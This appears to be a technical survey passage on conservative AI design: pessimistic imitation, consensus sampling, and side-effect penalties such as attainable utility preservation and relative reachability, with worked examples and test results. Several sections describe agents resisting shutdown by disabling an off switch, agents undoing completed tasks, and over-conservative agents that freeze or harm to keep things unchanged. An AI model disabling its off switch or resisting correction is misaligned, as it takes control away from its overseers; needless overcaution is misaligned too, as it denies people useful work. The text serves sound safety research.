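*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proposes, as a remedy, an imitator that underestimates how likely the person is to take each action. The imitator keeps a posterior over models of the person and selects the plausible ones by the same test as Bengio and colleagues' guardrail, in which a smaller α admits more models. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person to act. The idea comes from the pessimistic agent, which takes the worst case over models of the world rather than models of the person.

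Suppose the robot has two models of the driver, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and α is 0.01, so it takes both seriously:

| | Corridor | Side passage | Shortcut | Ask the driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (weight 0.9) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | – |
| Model B (weight 0.1) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | – |
| Bayesian imitator | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 |

If model A is true, the driver never takes the shortcut, but the Bayesian imitator takes it on 3% of trips. The pessimistic imitator never takes it and instead asks the driver on 30% of trips. Each time the driver answers by taking the corridor, the odds of model B fall by a third. After six such answers, model B's weight is below 1% and the pessimistic imitator stops asking. If the driver takes the shortcut even once, model A is ruled out.

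If a reward-seeking agent takes the shortcut with certainty, its KL divergence from the baseline is ln(1/0.03), or 3.5 nats, when the baseline is the Bayesian imitator, and infinite when it is the pessimistic one. As long as the set of plausible models contains the true one, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. The agent's KL divergence from the person is then no larger than its divergence from the pessimistic imitator, so any upper limit on its divergence from that imitator also applies to its divergence from the person.

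Full Bayesian imitation forbids only what the agent knows the person would never do. This version also forbids anything the person might never do. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

The extra strictness also affects harmless actions. Always taking the corridor is 0.51 nats from the pessimistic imitator but only 0.11 nats from the driver described by model A. Any policy that always acts is at least 0.36 nats from this imitator, because the imitator's action probabilities add up to only 0.7. If no action had positive probability under every model, every such policy would be infinitely far away. The agent must therefore be free to ask for help instead of acting.

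### How often it has to ask

As with the guardrail, the chance that the plausible set ever loses the true model is at most α/w, where w is the prior weight of the person's true policy. On the number of requests, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* proves that if θ is the probability of asking at each step and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

expected sum of θ³ over all time ≤ |A| × α^−3 × (24/w + 12)

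The imitator may never stop making queries, but it makes them less and less often. If C is the right-hand side, the expected fraction of the first T steps on which it makes a query is at most (C/T)^(1/3).

With three routes, w = 1/2 and a 1% chance of losing the true model, α is 0.005 and C is about 1.4 billion. The theorem then guarantees a share below 10% only after 1.4 × 10^12 trips. If w is 2^−20, C rises to about 10^32. For a fixed chance of failure, halving a small w multiplies the bound by 16. As with the pessimistic agent, letting the person act alone at first can raise w, unless most of the models behave almost alike during that period. The designer also has to choose α without knowing w, and the paper offers no general method for doing so.

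Actual requests can be far rarer than the theorem's limit. In the paper's example, an assistant imitates a travel agent who picks restaurant features for three demanding clients, each of whom leaves if the choices clearly stop matching their tastes. The assistant had about half a million models of the agent, including the true one, and α was 10^−14. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, with a recommendation needed in about three eighths of the steps, the assistant averaged 487 requests per run and no client left. The theorem's limit for this case is around 10^50 requests. However, the models were very simple and differed only in 12 probabilities, each with three possible values.

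The example reflects the paper's main purpose, imitation in a world that can't restart. Earlier theory let the learner begin again after each mistake. In the example, a lost client can't be recovered, so the imitator needs to avoid serious errors from the beginning. One theorem therefore limits the probability that the imitator causes an event that the person would be unlikely to cause. It requires that the world and the person respond in the same way whether the imitator or the person chose an action. Over 1,000 trips with the favourable settings above, this limit drops below 1 only for events that the person would cause with probability below about 10^−49,000, so in practice the theorem protects only against things the person would never do.

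All these guarantees fail if the set of models doesn't include the person's true policy. The theorem also bounds requests for help only for an imitator acting by itself. The bound doesn't cover an agent that pursues reward within the KL limit, because that agent may enter different situations.

### From ideal imitators to language models

No language model has been trained this way, and Cohen and colleagues regard an efficient approximation as an open problem. An ensemble of models could stand in for the plausible set, but they hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant hypothesis. That argument is hard to make because the models in an ensemble can share the same errors, as Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models did. The imitator would also struggle to finish long texts without asking for help. If the plausible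 models leave just 1% of the probability unassigned at each token, it has a less than 1% chance of completing a 500-token answer without asking.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that already works with existing models. The system draws an answer from one of k models, chosen at random. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average over all k. If it rejects R answers in a row, it abstains. The chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, whatever counts as unsafe. With the two driver models above, s = 1 and R = 1, this method is the same as the pessimistic imitator, except that it abstains on 30% of trips instead of asking. Allowing a second attempt reduces abstention to 9% but doubles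 the limit on risk.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its pictures. Picking a source at random would release a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never released one, and it abstained on 37% of prompts with R = 1 and on none with R = 4. The test was easy because the other two sources were the same image model and so agreed perfectly. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little in their outputs, which would make the system abstain almost always.

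Rescaling the probabilities avoids abstention but loses the guarantee. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes a "consensus" ensemble that gives each text its lowest probability under any member and then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the driver example, this would raise the side passage's probability from 0.10 to 0.14, above its probability under either model. The shortcut's probability would stay at 0, but a KL budget measured from this ensemble would no longer guarantee the same closeness to the driver.

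In the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another replied that if an agent can infer from past rewards what will be rewarded in a new situation, it can probably infer from past behaviour what would be normal there. The first reader thought rewards generalise further than behaviour, since a person might happily reward a cure for malaria even if it involved steps they would never have taken. Cohen and colleagues concede much of this, and claim only that their approach could lead to performance somewhat above human level without catastrophe.

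The Golden Handcuffs agent of Ebtekar and Cohen doesn't have to stay close to a model of its mentors. It may eventually combine familiar actions in ways no mentor would, which a tight KL limit would discourage.

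## Preserving the present state of the world

A designer can restrict an agent's effects instead of restricting its actions with a baseline policy. For instance, the designer can discourage the delivery robot from breaking a vase, whichever route it takes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the basic reason, which is that people's surroundings already suit them, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. Marklund and colleagues used the value of a world without the agent to judge its performance, but an agent can also use the present state of the world to choose its actions.

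### What the present state reveals

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) treat the state of the environment when a robot starts work as evidence of what people want. In their example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. She has been moving around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been taking care not to break it.

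Suppose Alice has walked past the vase five times, and each time someone who didn't care about it would have had a 50% chance of knocking it over. A careless Alice would have left it intact all five times with probability 1/32. If the robot initially considered a careful and a careless Alice equally likely, it is now 97% sure that she is careful.

The algorithm applies this reasoning to rewards that are weighted sums of features, such as the number of broken vases. It assumes that Alice usually chose actions that were good under her own weights θ, and calculates

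P(present state | θ) = sum of P(past | θ) over all pasts that lead to the present state

It then finds the most probable weights, given this likelihood and a prior over θ, and combines the inferred reward with the one Alice stated.

In one of the test worlds, a toy train ran along a track and broke if the robot stepped on it. A robot with a penalty for any change from the starting features broke the train immediately, because this kept the train in the same place. The robot that reasoned about Alice inferred that she wanted the train intact but didn't mind where it was. In another world, the train needed batteries, and one of the original two was missing. The same robot inferred that Alice was willing to use batteries to keep the train running, and delivered the remaining one. Robots that treated using a battery as a side effect let the train stop unless the stated reward included keeping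 it running.

The method learns only about things that Alice had a chance to spoil. When the vase was far from any sensible route between her known starting point and her goal, the robot could infer nothing about her preferences from the unbroken vase, and broke it. When the robot didn't know where she had started, it avoided the vase, because some of the routes she might have taken would have broken it. The method would also fail to infer that people want oxygen in the air, since human action did not put it there.

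The robot also needs a rough idea of how long Alice has been acting. Two apples in a basket suggest that she likes picking apples if she has been acting for only a few steps, but not if she has been acting for 100. The robot may also carry out a task it has inferred, such as picking more apples, instead of the one Alice set.

These experiments used hand-written features and a known model of the environment. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced both with learned components and reproduced a skill in a physics simulator from a single state. The inference can therefore work in more complex environments, but the skill had to be visible in that state.

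### Attainable utility preservation

A designer can also protect the environment without modelling the people in it. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) observe that designers can correct a faulty reward after seeing its effects. They can redirect a factory robot that goes to the wrong place, but a better reward comes too late if the robot has already broken expensive equipment. The robot should therefore preserve its ability to pursue the correct goal, even though it hasn't been given that goal.

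Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), has the agent preserve its ability to pursue a set of other goals instead. The designer supplies auxiliary reward functions R₁ to R_N, which can be random. Let Q_i(s, a) be the highest discounted reward the agent could expect under R_i if it took action a in state s and then did its best to pursue R_i. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then

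penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

AUP reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

where R is the proxy reward. The agent never has to pursue the auxiliary goals. The scale, which here requires positive auxiliary rewards, ensures that doubling all of them makes no difference. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as the designer's belief about how wrong R might be.

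Suppose that the delivery robot would break a vase by taking the shortcut, and that each route counts as a single action. The table shows how well the robot could still do on three auxiliary goals.

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Corridor | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the vase upright | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Reach the charging bay | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Reach the lift | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Penalty / scale | 0 | 2/24 | 12/24 |

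With proxy rewards of 5 and 10, the corridor is worth 5 − λ/12 and the shortcut 10 − λ/2. The robot takes the shortcut if λ is below 12, takes the corridor if λ is between 12 and 60, and stays put if λ is above 60.

Part of the penalty for taking the corridor is for an improvement, because the robot ends up closer to the lift. Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses so that the agent has less reason to resist being switched off. A robot that is switched off can pursue hardly any goal, so preventing shutdown greatly increases what it can achieve, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from resisting shutdown.

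If none of the auxiliary goals had involved the vase, both routes would have had the same penalty and the robot would have taken the shortcut whenever it moved. Yet in one test, five random auxiliary goals were enough to keep the agent from pushing a crate into a corner. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to increase and decrease together.

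### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure an agent's impact by the states it can no longer reach. A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can return to a reference state. In one of their test worlds, a box blocks the way to the goal, and the agent can't restore the original arrangement whichever way it pushes the box. The simpler measure therefore gives every push the maximum penalty, so the agent takes the shortest route, which leaves the box stuck in a corner.

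Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states:

penalty = average over states s of max(0, reachability of s from the reference state − reachability of s from the current state)

Reachability is 1 for the state the agent is already in and lower for states that take longer to reach. An undiscounted version measures only whether the agent can reach a state. Pushing a box into a corner makes more states unreachable than pushing it to the side, so the agent pushes it to the side, even though that route is slightly longer.

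Krakovna and colleagues wanted a measure that distinguishes breaking one vase from breaking a hundred, but the undiscounted version does so only weakly. If every combination of broken and intact vases counts as a separate state, breaking the first vase puts half of all states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking all 100 gives a penalty of almost 1, only twice as much. The researchers suggest giving more weight to the states people value most, but someone would then have to supply those values.

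A version of relative reachability is a special case of AUP in which each state has its own auxiliary goal. Relative reachability requires calculations for every pair of states, whereas AUP can use only a few goals.

### The choice of reference point

Both methods compare the agent's effects with some reference state. Using the starting state, the most obvious choice, can lead the agent to prevent changes that would happen without it. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. With the starting state as the reference, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt so that nobody could eat it.

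A second choice is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The customer eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose a vase is about to fall off a belt and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so every later step with an intact vase carries a penalty. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

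Turner and colleagues proposed stepwise inaction, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing keeps it safe, so the agent leaves it alone.

This can miss delayed effects. Suppose people will switch off the robot unless it disables the switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, with a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch at the first step has a penalty of at most 1, because the robot could instead do nothing for one step and disable it at the next. The penalty would be about 250 if the comparison were with being switched off. The remedy is to compare the results of each option after simulating several further steps of doing nothing.

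Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five small grid worlds. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet being delivered to someone.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
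| AUP, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction from the start | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, stepwise, no simulated future | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, stepwise, penalty on losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, stepwise, full version | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction from the start | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

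Relative reachability fails two tests because of its reference point and because it penalises only losses of reachability. Turner and colleagues expect it to pass both with their choices of reference point and penalty. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, the undiscounted version passed the vase test even when the reference point was inaction from the start. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so the agent received no penalty for it and had nothing to gain by putting the vase back.

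### When doing nothing is a poor guide

Stepwise inaction also removes the incentive to undo effects that people would want undone. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. In the simulated future, the robot does nothing after opening the door, so the real robot incurs the penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't cancel that penalty.

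*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposes giving an agent extra reward for remaining able to perform tasks that people might set later. The agent is allowed to undo its effects, so the approach keeps rewarding it for a completed task to stop it from undoing that task. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no distinct point of completion. An agent that keeps earning reward after finishing would also have a reason to avoid shutdown.

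Krakovna and colleagues point out that on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so a car that uses inaction as its reference has no penalty for spilling coffee on its seats. A better reference would be to keep following the road, but this kind of reference has to be defined separately for each task.

In chaotic environments, even an ordinary movement may eventually change the weather. An agent that can predict this will see every action as having a large impact. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes, averaged over outside disturbances, instead of comparing two particular futures. They knew of no method that did this.

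### A test with billions of states

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns reward for creating or removing certain patterns, and the side-effect score measures how much the agent disturbs green patterns that do not affect the reward. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to four of these tasks with just one auxiliary reward. This reward came from a neural network trained to compress images of the game, collected during random exploration, into a single number.

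The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Create patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A penalty for any difference from the starting state caused fewer side effects than AUP on the second and third tasks, where the patterns were static, but earned less reward. On the last task, it usually earned no reward. AUP restricts agents less because it penalises reversible changes only lightly. If the agent can move between two states in at most k steps in either direction, the best attainable value of any reward between 0 and 1 differs between them by at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and k = 5, this bound is about 4.9 out of a possible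 100.

Turner and colleagues tested the agents in the same environments used for training, so these figures don't show how well the caution transfers to new ones. Four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one, unlike in the earlier grid worlds, and the researchers could not fully explain why. When they raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving.

### Learning which changes are acceptable

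Some tasks require a large change. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A penalty allows this if the reward is high enough, whereas a strict ban on irreversible actions does not. But the penalty doesn't distinguish broken eggs from other losses of the same size. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant where a penalty on the mass of waste might favour a process that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. A penalty could also discourage a welcome side effect, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost.

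Adjusting λ may not help. Suppose the value of keeping the vase upright in the corridor example were 1 instead of 10. The relative penalties would then be 2/15 for the corridor and 3/15 for the shortcut. The robot would take the shortcut if λ were below 50 and stay put if it were above 50, so no value of λ would make it choose the corridor. A designer who started with a high λ and lowered it until the robot did something useful would find that the robot took the shortcut and broke the vase.

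Stuart Armstrong argues in *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so* that methods for keeping an agent near a baseline are too "syntactic", because their formulas don't represent which side effects are bad. He proposes that the agent learn this from what usually happens. For example, people often eat the sushi they order, and rarely put precious vases on unsafe conveyor belts. The agent would observe many simulated worlds where human characters live acceptably, and learn which features normally change and which stay the same.

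Armstrong expects the resulting agent to be far too conservative. A surgical AI, for example, might hurt its patients to keep their post-operative pain at the usual level. The second stage would therefore make the agent less conservative while preserving as much of its avoidance of bad side effects as possible. The proposal is a research plan without results, and it doesn't specify how the agent would distinguish welcome changes from harmful ones. In the discussion, one of the researchers behind *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* asked how the proposal would differ from inferring a reward from people's behaviour.

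An agent could also ask its designer for feedback when an action has a high impact penalty, as Lindner and colleagues suggest, instead of automatically counting the penalty against the action. Training agents to ask may be hard. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that research on unrequested changes by language-model agents has mostly focused on evaluation rather than training. It compares ways of training agents on negative examples, and none of the resulting agents learned to ask which contact the user meant when the request was unclear.

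People's options also need protection, and preserving the agent's own options may not protect them. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this criticism of both AUP and the future-task method. A delivery robot could block a door with a trolley that it can easily move but a person in a wheelchair cannot. The robot's own abilities would hardly change, so its penalty would be small. The paper instead proposes a veto based on harm to the people the agent is meant to care for.

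### Adjusting caution from experience

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP to language-model agents and replace the fixed λ with one that changes as the agent works. Instead of values for auxiliary goals, they use scores q_i from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models. The agent chooses the action that maximises

(its own score for the action) − λ × Σ |q_i(action) − q_i(fallback action)|

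After each step, λ changes by η × (loss − α), where the loss measures the harm done, α is the average loss the designer will tolerate, and η is the step size. The agent becomes more cautious after a loss above α and less cautious after a loss below it.

Adding up these changes shows that the average loss exceeds α only to the extent that λ has risen overall. But λ can't rise indefinitely. Above some threshold λ̄ the agent always chooses the fallback, which Overman and Bayati assume is harmless. With losses between 0 and 1, the average loss over T steps is therefore at most

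α + ((λ̄ − initial λ)/η + 1) / T

If λ starts at 0, λ̄ is 1, η is 0.1 and α is 5%, the limit is 16% after 100 steps and 5.1% after 10,000. The guarantee holds for any sequence of situations, as long as every action other than the fallback gets a different score from at least one overseer.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games with labels for ethical violations such as deception and theft. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options. These are averages over 10 runs of one game:

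| Rule | Avoidable violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the action with fewest violations | 0% | 35.0 |
| α = 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| α = 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| α = 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At α = 15%, the agent committed far fewer violations than the unrestricted one without earning less. However, the method depends on measuring each loss, and in this test another copy of Sonnet identified the violations. AUP was meant for harms that nobody has listed, but this λ responds only to harms the designer can already detect.

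Overman and Bayati acknowledge that a limit on the long-run rate of harm is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. With η = 0.1 and α = 5%, each safe step lowers λ by 0.005, so 200 safe steps in a row lower it by 1. An agent that has gone a long time without an accident may therefore use very little caution when it first meets a serious danger.
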